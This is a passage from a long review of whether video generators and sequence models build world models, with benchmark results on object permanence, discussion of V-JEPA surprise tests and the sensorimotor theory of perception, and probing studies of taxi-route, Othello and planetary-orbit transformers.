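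To measure the effect, they had a 1.3-billion-parameter game generator, Matrix-Game 2, leave a scene and return to it. They then compared its two versions of the scene using DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The lengths are in chunks, the short pieces in which the model generates video:

| Path | Length | Recent frames only | WorldTrace |
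|---|---|---|---|
| Out and back | 8 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Out and back | 16 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Out and back | 32 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Turn of 90° | 4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Turn of 180° | 8 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Turn of 360° | 8 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Without the old frames, the generator soon draws a different place. The gain comes from both keeping old frames and making them findable, but the table doesn't separate the two effects, because a model that keeps only recent frames never looks up an old one. Keeping the details also matters, since a version of WorldTrace that stored only averages did no better than the short window.

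WorldTrace hardly improved the full turn, which makes it the most interesting result. The lengths suggest that the camera turned back after 90° and 180° but went all the way round for 360°. If so, the user returns to the starting view from the other side, and the generator has to treat four quarter turns as equivalent to no turn. The robot in the ring of four cells has the same problem, since one step clockwise and three steps anticlockwise lead to the same place. A generator can retrace its steps with a record of its own stream, but closing a circle requires information about the structure of space. The generator may also have turned too far or not far enough. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) notes that current models often do one or the other, which makes comparisons between frames that ought to match unreliable.

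### Turning away more than once

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators by turning the camera away from people, objects and places and then back, up to three times. It compared each returning view with the original. From the first return to the third, the average score fell by 0.23 for an object's appearance and by 0.22 for a person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

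Part of this decline comes from the camera, which ended up further from its intended direction after each turn. But places also became less recognisable in videos where the camera left and returned correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that each new piece of video depends on what the model generated earlier, including its mistakes. A generator that redraws a red chair as slightly orange on the first return may copy the orange chair on the second. In that case the generator still has a record of the chair, but the record is now wrong.

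They also varied which earlier frames one generator, LingBot-World-v2, could use. It scored 0.56 for object appearance with its full history, 0.43 with only recent frames, and 0.53 with recent frames plus older ones that showed the part of the scene now coming into view. Since only the available frames differed, the drop to 0.43 is a clear case of forgetting. But missing frames can't explain why LingBot-World-v2, even with its full history, did so much worse than HY-WorldPlay, the best of the nine on unchanging scenes, which reached 0.88.

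When a model loses track of a hidden object, it may be failing to use information it has stored. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found this kind of failure in V-JEPA 2, without any actions involved. The encoder still carried information about a ball in a closed box, but the predictor's output almost never contained the ball.

Robots need this kind of memory because their arms often block their cameras. *PrimeSim* (2026) is a video generator trained on recordings of robots. In one example, a gripper hides a shoe for several seconds, and the shoe reappears in the same position and at the same size. The model draws on selected earlier frames as well as the latest one. This is only one example, and since the shoe hadn't moved, the model could have copied it from an earlier frame.

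### Memories that store a map

Some designers give the generator an explicit spatial memory. *AgiWorld* (2026) estimates how far away each visible point is and places the points in a shared three-dimensional space, each linked to the frame that showed it. Before generating a new view, it finds the stored points whose surface would face the camera with nothing nearer blocking them. It then gives the generator the frames linked to those points.

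A memory like this should make it possible to detect when a full turn has brought the camera back to its starting direction, if its record of the camera's direction is accurate. But its designers built in the spatial structure, so good results would show that spatial memory is useful, not that the generator learned about space by predicting video.

Such memory also has drawbacks. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes a trade-off between stored points, which preserve the shape of a scene but are hard to update, and stored frames, which handle movement better but preserve shape poorly. *WorldCrafter* (2026) warns that tying new views closely to stored ones can restrict how things move. For example, if the memory places a dog beside the gate, the generator tends to put it there again, even if the dog was running when the camera turned away.

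*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 generators on events that should continue while the camera is elsewhere. In one, the camera turns away when a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. An AI judge answered questions about each of the 9,600 videos. The score, from 0 to 1, is the judge's average confidence in the right answers. Only 2,073 videos could be scored after a return, because in the others the cat or other target never left the view, never came back or was unrecognisable.

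| System | What it has to work with | Target left and returned | State score in view | State score after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | three-dimensional record made from a video | 73% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| VerseCrafter | three-dimensional record | 28% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Spatia | three-dimensional record | 26% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| InSpatio World | a video of the scene | 62% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Wan-Fun 2.2-A14B | its own internal state | 18% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

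A record of the scene helps bring the target back into view, especially when the system starts from a video. It doesn't help bring the target back in the right condition, since the systems with a three-dimensional record scored no higher on this measure than the two without one. Model size doesn't seem to help either, since in the Wan-Fun 2.1 family the score after a return fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

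Lu and colleagues conclude that generators tend to resume an event from where the camera left it, but their average scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. All three systems with a three-dimensional record scored higher after the camera returned than while the target was in view. The two scores come from different sets of videos, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the generators were already showing many events incorrectly before the camera turned away. Low scores may therefore partly reflect trouble depicting an event, such as a cat jumping, and not only trouble remembering it.

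After a return, Gen3C scored 0.71 on events in which something moved to a new place, but 0.56 on events in which something changed without moving, such as cloth being folded. Lu and colleagues explain that a record of where surfaces were can't supply a change the system never saw. This is plausible, but changes without movement also scored worse while they were in view, so it can explain only part of the gap.

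### Events that continue unseen

Mill's examples of the fire that goes out and the corn that ripens are harder than a shoe behind a gripper, because an old frame no longer gives the right answer. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) runs tests of this kind on processes such as melting ice and pouring water. The experimenters turn the camera away, block the view with an object or switch off the light, then check whether the process has continued. Switching off the light is useful because the camera doesn't move, so errors in camera control can't explain a failure.

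WorldMemBench includes 60 events of its own. On these, HY-WorldPlay, which was best at preserving unchanging scenes, came third from last with 0.29, while LingBot-World scored highest with 0.81. The scoring gives zero to any event that doesn't visibly start before the camera turns away, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of its events. Dividing its score by that share gives about 93% correct answers for the events it did start, though these may have been the easier ones. Most of its failures came from not starting the event, rather than from freezing it once it was out of view, so a better memory for hidden things wouldn't fix them.

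A generator can also do well on a memory test by keeping the view nearly still, which leaves it little to remember. *MemoBench* (2026) reports that models without camera control raised their consistency scores this way. Models with camera control did turn away from objects, but this alone didn't give them object permanence. No model scored above 0.6 for bringing objects back.

The right answer in these tests is often unclear. In Animal-AI, the simulator records where the reward is at every moment, but when a dog runs out of view in a generated park, there may be no fact about where it is until the generator draws it again. *World Observer* (2026) criticises several of the benchmarks for relying on an AI judge, which can assess whether the dog's return looks natural but not whether the dog is where its unseen run would have taken it. A dog that reappears beside the gate might look natural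 even though, at its earlier speed, it should have reached the pond.

One remedy is to keep calculating what happens out of view. LiveWorld explicitly updates hidden objects over time, but in Lu and colleagues' tests it scored 0.60 for the state of targets when they returned to view, no better than systems that don't do this. *World Observer* instead generates a panoramic video of the whole surroundings alongside the user's view. Objects that leave the user's view still appear in the panorama, so the model no longer has to represent anything outside its own video.

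## Video models that learn without acting

Interactive video generators learn from footage paired with a user's actions. Other video models learn from footage alone, so they can be used to test a strong claim of the sensorimotor theory. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, writes that only a creature with certain bodily skills, such as a basic familiarity with how moving the eyes or hands affects the senses, could be a perceiver. If he is right, a model trained only on footage should be unable to perceive objects, however much footage it has seen. Experiments can test whether such a model has learned what perceivers know about objects, such as that a ball behind a screen still exists, though they can't settle whether it perceives anything in Noë's sense.

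### One kitten walks and the other rides

The best-known evidence that action matters comes from a 1963 study by Held and Hein, who also ran the experiments with prisms. They took ten pairs of kittens that had grown up in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism passed its movements on to the other, which couldn't. Both therefore received equivalent visual stimulation, but only the first kitten produced it by walking.

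Held and Hein then checked whether each kitten put out its paws as it approached a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at an approaching object. The kittens that had walked behaved normally, while those that had ridden failed the tests.

So equivalent visual input is not enough for a kitten to develop normal visually guided behaviour. The carried kittens may still have been able to see objects, because each test required a movement in response. A kitten that saw the surface clearly but had never connected sight with its own legs would also have failed to put out its paws. The carried kitten's experience was misleading as well as incomplete, because its view changed with the other kitten's steps whatever it did with its own legs. A video model makes no movements during training, so it doesn't face this conflict.

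Later work suggests that kittens acquire visual coordination in parts. Hein reported that kittens can't learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight. He also suggested that eye movements might provide an innate link between seeing and moving. So the carried kittens more likely lacked particular skills than sight in general.

### Pictures seen in a flash

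People can recognise a picture shown for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes to another part of it. This looks like seeing without exploring. O'Regan and Noë's answer about paralysed people, that perceiving takes knowledge of the effects of movement rather than movement itself, applies here too. Somebody who recognises a dog in a flashed picture has spent years looking at dogs with moving eyes.

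The answer is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test on adults. *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision* (2017) proposes a human version of the kitten experiment. One person explores a scene with their eyes, while another receives exactly the same changing input but can't affect it by moving their eyes. The theory seems to predict that only the first will see normally. But if the second did too, a defender could say that they were relying on what they had learned before the experiment. A model trained only on video has no such history, so it is a better test case than an adult.

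Other critics say the theory needs stored images after all. Tatler (2001), in *Re-presenting the case for representation*, cites evidence that people briefly keep a picture-like record of each fixation, and argues that the theory itself requires the visual system to retain and compare inputs. This is hard to deny, because people can learn from an eye movement how the image changes only if they retain something of the earlier image.

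Vision scientists also disagree about how much a single glance provides. Gur argued in 2024 that perception depends entirely on the snapshots the eye takes when it lands on a new point. Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues reply in *The visual system does not operate like a camera* (2025) that vision also uses the changes over time produced by eye movements, even the small ones that continue while the gaze seems fixed. If they are right, movement matters even within a glance. But this would support only the weaker view, that action is a way to get useful input, and a video already contains changes over time.

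### Measuring a model's surprise

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them two similar events, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen is lifted. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that it violated the infants' expectations.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a test of this kind to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, V-JEPA receives videos with large parts hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors of the hidden parts. The model never receives an action or a label. For the test, Garrido and colleagues hid the future instead and measured

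surprise = |p(f(past frames)) − f*(future frames)|

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor and f* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the correct answer. V-JEPA passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video in a pair.

The model chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple animations, where guessing would give 50%. On two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, it scored 66% and 62%. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, as did VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and two large language models that accept video.

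A smaller version of V-JEPA, trained only on online tutorials, beat untrained networks on object permanence on all three benchmarks, scoring 86% against 51% on IntPhys. But on GRASP it showed no significant gain over them for solidity (objects can't pass through one another) or for collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest this may be because collisions are rare in the training videos, because the model handles only three or four seconds at a time, or because an agent has to interact with objects itself to learn how they interact.

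The last suggestion would fit the sensorimotor theory, but the results don't favour it over the other suggestions. The same model scored 98% on judging whether one object properly supports another, which is also a relation between objects. If action were necessary for any knowledge of objects, V-JEPA should have failed on permanence as well.

### Harder tests, and what surprise responds to

V-JEPA's success didn't carry over to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 videos with detailed lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either continues straight or bounces. Continuing straight is possible only without the brick, and bouncing only with it. A model that always rated the same movement as more surprising,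 whether or not the brick was there, would get half the answers right.

People classified 96.4% of the videos in the main set correctly. V-JEPA scored 53.8% and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, even though Bordes and colleagues reported the best result from a range of settings. The models were even closer to chance when they judged single videos, as the people did. Memory may be part of the problem, because a model that handles a few seconds of video can lose track of an object that stays hidden for longer. Xie and Alanwar's result with the ball in a closed box suggests another possibility, that V-JEPA 2 retains the object but leaves it out of its predictions.

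Surprise may also be a poor measure of what the model knows. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, but V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average for stopping in both cases. The error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible.

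Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose a cut-off for surprise, then used it to classify single clips. Accuracy was 53.9%, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally. The cut-off misclassified about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the ball came to rest on the solid platform.

In another experiment, replacing a moving clip with a single frame repeated throughout raised the average error, even though an unchanging picture should be the easiest thing to predict and V-JEPA 2's training had included many still images repeated as video. Changing the colours of a whole clip, however, lowered the error.

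These findings make a high error on a single clip weak evidence that a model has detected something impossible, and a low score on IntPhys 2 weak evidence that it has learned nothing about objects. They don't account for V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys. That benchmark also uses matched sets of four, so a model that merely had lower error on certain movements would have scored about 50%.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tried to bring V-JEPA's training closer to a child's experience by using 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three young children. Much like the carried kitten, the model saw the results of a child's movements but had no access to the movements themselves. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2.

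Su and colleagues suggest adding data about the child's movements. This is worth trying, but their result doesn't show it would help. In the same comparison, a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and a V-JEPA 2 model trained on over a million hours of varied footage scored 52%. When every model scores near chance, the test can't show which kind of experience is missing. Children also see far more than 472 hours.

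### Reading physics from a video generator

Surprise comes from the model's own prediction errors, so the experimenter doesn't have to teach the model which events are impossible. But surprise also rises when a possible event is hard to predict. A probe can find information that the prediction error obscures, but the experimenter has to train the probe on clips labelled as possible or impossible.

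In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of three video diffusion models to tell possible videos from impossible ones. These models generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To find out how a model represents an existing video, the researchers ran this process backwards, from the video to the noise, and recorded the network's internal states along the way.

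Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators did better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. On the compressed video that enters the generator, a probe was right only half the time, so the generator's processing made the information accessible. The information was easiest to read from the middle layers, as *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found for V-JEPA.

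Linear probes also recovered physical quantities from the generators' states. For videos of a ball flying through the air, they recovered its starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting speed with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99. This is more informative than the yes-or-no result, because a model would need position and speed to predict where the ball goes next.

There are good reasons not to conclude that generators understand physics better than V-JEPA 2 does. On IntPhys 2, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%, and neither type had a clear lead. The probe's accuracy also depends on how the experimenters run the generator backwards. The probe for WAN-1.3B was right 82% of the time with 100 steps but only 57% with 20, although the generator could still recreate the video fairly well with 20. The 71% for V-JEPA 2 isn't comparable with the 98% for V-JEPA, because the probes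 judged single videos, while the surprise test compared pairs.

It is also unclear whether the generators use this information. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while WAN-1.3B generated a video, then used their probes to judge how plausible the result was. Noise in the early layers reduced plausibility the most, although the probes worked best on the middle layers. But noise in an early layer could spoil a video in many ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate an effect specific to physics. Generators produce videos that break physical laws even when their internal states distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

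Hristov and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in V-JEPA 2. A linear probe was right 57.9% of the time on new scenes from IntPhys 2, compared with 50.0% for a probe given only simple pixel statistics. V-JEPA 2 had therefore learned a little about which events are possible, even though its surprise didn't reliably reflect this.

### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model in two stages, which helps to separate what it learns from video alone from what action data adds. In the first stage, the model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without actions. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video with the arm's actions recorded. This predictor receives the current image, the gripper's position and its next movement, and predicts the encoder's vectors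 for the next image.

The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans towards a picture of the goal, as Wang and colleagues' block-pushing model does. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Each figure is an average over 20 attempts:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
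|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Both systems could move the arm, but V-JEPA 2-AC was much better at most tasks that involved objects. In the last two tasks, which look harder than grasping, the system also received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps by itself.

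Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings before Assran and colleagues trained it further on the robot data, so it had much more action data than V-JEPA 2-AC. This suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC got much of its skill with objects from video, though the comparison is imperfect because Octo copies actions while V-JEPA 2-AC plans them. More video doesn't always help. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage and then on the same kind of robot data, never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. It also took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

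In terms of the sensorimotor theory, the robot recordings seem to have supplied mainly the apparatus-related contingencies, which link a command to the movement of this arm in the image. The system's remaining errors fit this interpretation. In one example the gripper had to move ten centimetres, and the model's predictions favoured a movement in the right direction but only half as long. The system was also sensitive to camera position. If the robot's base was out of view, the image didn't show which way "forward" was for the arm. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

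The division isn't complete, since the robot recordings also show objects being gripped and moved. But if an agent could learn about objects only by acting, 62 hours would be very little time to learn all it knows about them.

Training with actions doesn't make a model's prediction error a good guide to physics either. Hristov and colleagues tested three world models that take actions as input. All three made larger errors when given the wrong action for the same outcome, so they were using the actions. But their errors also rose when only the colours changed.

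### What a film leaves out

Some knowledge can't come from images alone. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, give the example of an agent that changes colour in a fixed cycle. In one world the order is red, green, blue, and in another it is red, blue, green. Unordered pictures from either world contain the same three colours, so no learner could tell which world the pictures came from. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove more generally that any set of unordered images could have come from several worlds in which actions have different effects.

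In one example, a disc moves around a square whose opposite edges join, so that a step up from the top leads to the bottom. A network trained on still pictures recovered the disc's two coordinates, but not the fact that the edges join. A second network learned that from transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture.

The paper's title is broader than its proof, which covers unordered pictures but not video. A film of the disc would show it leaving at the top and reappearing at the bottom, and a film of the colours changing in one direction would show their order. But a film doesn't record what caused each change. It contains S in S = φ(M, E) but not M, so a learner has to infer which changes came from movement and which from the environment.

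Camera movement is often easy to infer from video. If a whole room slides left across the screen, the camera has almost certainly turned right, because rooms normally stay still. Footage therefore contains a good deal of information about action, even without labels. When somebody films a table while walking round it, a model can learn how the table's outline changes with the camera's movement, which is an object-related contingency. But the footage doesn't show which command would move the model's own camera round the table, so the model can't learn that from it.

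Some researchers try to infer the missing actions through inverse dynamics without labels. Their models describe the change between two frames with a short code and treat that code as the action. But the code can describe anything that changed. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of a clip in which an agent pushes something while the camera and the background also move. A code can reproduce the clip accurately while mixing the push, which is the agent's only action, with the other movements. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that one such method performed poorly when the background moved, and that a small number of true action labels improved it considerably. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed only a small amount of data with actions after training on a large amount without them.

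Footage of people handling things isn't always good training data either. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, it scored almost at chance on IntPhys. Training on the 128 hours of tutorials worked much better, although the collection of short clips is at least as large. Seeing other people's actions close up wasn't enough, perhaps because the clips were too brief or too similar to one another.

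Enactivists object that even a model that learned everything in the footage would lack something. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* treats this lack as a difference in kind rather than accuracy. In its traffic-light example, the system "has nothing to fall back on" when the light breaks down or somebody has to stop the traffic.

This is right about a film that shows only the light. But street footage also shows pedestrians pressing the button at a crossing, and a model could learn that the light tends to change afterwards. Whether it could learn that the button works depends on what else the footage shows. Suppose the button is disconnected, the light changes every minute anyway, and pedestrians press the button whenever they have to wait. Every press is then followed by a change, just as it would be if the button worked. To find out whether it works, the model would have to compare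 how long people waited when they pressed and when they didn't, and the two groups might differ in other ways, for example because people press more often when traffic is heavy. An agent at the crossing could toss a coin each time to decide whether to press, and then compare its waiting times with and without pressing.

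## Sequence models that predict well from a faulty map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers trained on lists of turns through Manhattan had learned the street map. The lists didn't record what anyone saw on the way, so they were almost the opposite of film, which shows how a scene changes but leaves out the commands that moved the camera. To predict the next turn, a model has to know which streets leave the current junction.

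### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers had the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides but not the drivers' routes, so they generated routes on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They made three sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks. Each sequence gives the start, the destination, the compass direction of every turn and an end marker. It contains no information about the streets except that the turns in it are possible.

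On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The turn that a model rated most likely at each step was legal in nearly 100% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a made-up one only when the model made an illegal turn. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

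They also forced the taxi to make random legal turns, always leaving a possible way to the destination. These are the percentages of routes that stayed legal:

| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest after random changes | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes average just under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a forced turn at each one would affect about a third of the routes. The first model's success rate fell by about that much, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make the model fail.

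### Two measures on four junctions

To measure such faults, Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. (Predictive state representations rest on a similar idea.)

Their compression measure takes two histories that lead to the same junction with the same destination. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model gives every step in them a probability above 1% after the other. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

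Their distinction measure takes two histories that lead to different places. Let D be the set of continuations that are really possible after the first history but not the second, and let D′ be the set that the model allows after the first but not the second. T and M contain the continuations in D and D′ that stop at the first turn to reveal a difference. Then

recall = |T ∩ D′| / |T|

precision = |M ∩ D| / |M|

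Recall is low when the model misses real differences, and precision is low when it finds differences that don't exist.

For an invented example, take four junctions at the corners of a square, with two-way streets along the west, south and east sides but none along the north:

| Junction | Possible turns |
|---|---|
| North-west | south |
| South-west | north, east |
| South-east | north, west |
| North-east | south |

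A taxi starts at the north-west junction. The histories "south, north, south" and "south, east, west" both take it to the south-west junction, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The history "south, north" takes it back to the north-west, while "south, east, north" takes it to the north-east. The next turn from either of these junctions must be south, but the turn after that can be east only if the taxi was in the north-west, and west only if it was in the north-east.

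Suppose a model always predicts that the taxi will go back the way it came. This is always legal on two-way streets, so the model's next-step accuracy is 100% after the first turn, but it fails both measures. At the south-west junction, it allows only "north, south, north…" after the first history and "east, west, east…" after the second, so it treats one place as two. At both northern junctions, it allows only "south, north, south…", so it treats them as the same place, and its recall is zero.

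Next-step accuracy can be misleading because it only requires a model to predict one legal turn. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal turns after every history, it has recovered the whole map. Near-perfect next-step accuracy is much weaker evidence. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs deep, and may choose any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of states.

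The taxi models scored as follows:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could distinguish places but often treated two routes to the same place differently. The low recall of the other two models is harder to interpret because T includes turns that no efficient driver would make. A model of efficient drivers should give those turns very low probabilities even if it represents the streets accurately.

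Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make a related point about chess models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They note that theory suggests we can hope at best for a model that produces only valid sequences, not one that produces every valid sequence. They therefore search for legal move sequences that lead a model to predict an illegal move. The test with forced turns is fairer to the taxi models for the same reason, since a model can pass it without ever giving a high probability to a pointless turn.

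### A second look inside the taxi model

The 2024 results became a standard example of good prediction without a coherent world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the model trained on random walks. They averaged the model's internal states at each junction, then located the taxi by finding the average closest to the model's current state. For 99.6% of junctions, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

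The researchers also edited the model's state, replacing the pattern for the taxi's junction with the pattern for another junction one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new junction. It chose that turn in 8% of tests when they inserted the pattern for a random junction, and in none when they made no edit. Linear probes could predict where each legal turn would lead, with 89% accuracy at junctions left out of the probes' training.

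Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to how the model stores its map. The patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, so when the signal for the true junction is weak, the pattern for a wrong one can take over, and the model makes a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides. The start and destination were typically 32 turns apart in the rides used to draw the map, but nine in training. States at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the destination made up 5% of those the model visited, but accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map.

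On this account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. The compression measure can't distinguish this fault from a faulty map. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared junction from the model's state after both histories in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the measure. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the measure also tests whether the model can complete a long ride.

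As a further check, they strengthened the signal for the true junction throughout each ride. The share of rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but 0.69 is still far from perfect, so either the repair was incomplete or something else is also wrong. The model also has to keep track of its position to be able to rely on its map.

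The defence doesn't extend to the model trained on shortest routes, where the same method reliably located the taxi at only 13% of junctions. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had recovered the current junction from that model 91% of the time, so estimates of what the model encodes depend heavily on the probe. Its performance collapses after a single forced turn, which is clearer evidence that it can't use whatever it encodes.

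Making the model larger doesn't solve the problem. When Beckmann and colleagues forced the least likely legal turn three times out of four, the large random-walk model reached its destination in 63% of rides, compared with 78% for a much narrower one.

A different training objective might help more. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so it has little need to summarise them in one state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an objective that trains the model to predict its own next internal state from its present state and the next item in the sequence. The paper proves that a model which did both tasks perfectly would have a state containing everything in the history relevant to the future. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two narrow models, the added objective raised street-probe accuracy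 from 82% to 95%, but compression only from 0.52 to 0.56.

### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only a code for the square chosen at each move, with no information about the board or the rules.

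The model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without the quarter of possible games that begin with one particular opening move. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

A non-linear probe could read the contents of each square from the model's state with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they did worse because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes work once they use the same categories.

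Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the model. They adjusted the model's internal state until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, then let the model predict the next move. If the model used the board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. Measured against those moves, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing and extra moves. The method worked equally well on positions that can't occur in a legal game, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model could not have been recalling similar positions from training. Zhang's experiment with *Breakout* showed only that larger edits had larger effects, whereas here the predictions changed to match the edited board.

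The Othello model trained on random games also did well on Vafa and colleagues' measures, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both parts of distinction. A model of the same design trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When the researchers replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game model's games stayed legal, compared with only 5% of the championship model's. The championship model did better under probing, where Li and colleagues could read the board state from its activations with an error rate of 9.4%.

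The two Othello models were trained on different amounts of data as well as different kinds, because there were only about 140,000 championship games. The taxi models help separate these factors. The randomly altered shortest routes contained 14 times as much data as the plain ones, and the model trained on them was 17 times larger, but its compression score was no better. The random walks contained less than three times as much data as the altered routes, and a model of the same size trained on them scored ten times higher. The way the routes were chosen therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data.

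Random moves are informative because they don't depend on anyone's purpose. A driver who always takes the best route never shows what lies beyond a wrong turn. Random data still leave gaps. The random walks used to train the taxi model seldom included long rides that were still far from their destination, and the model failed most often on these.

### Planets without gravity

The random-walk model's map suits the task it learned, but a model can also predict accurately from a state that is little use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, in which a planet's motion follows from the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies in the system.

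Their method, the inductive-bias probe, fine-tunes copies of the model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. It then compares the copies' answers to new inputs. When the states are separate and the answers are yes or no, there are two scores:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

Here m is a fine-tuned copy, x and x′ are two inputs, and the probability is taken over many tasks and pairs of inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They need both scores because a copy that gave every input the same answer would respect state perfectly.

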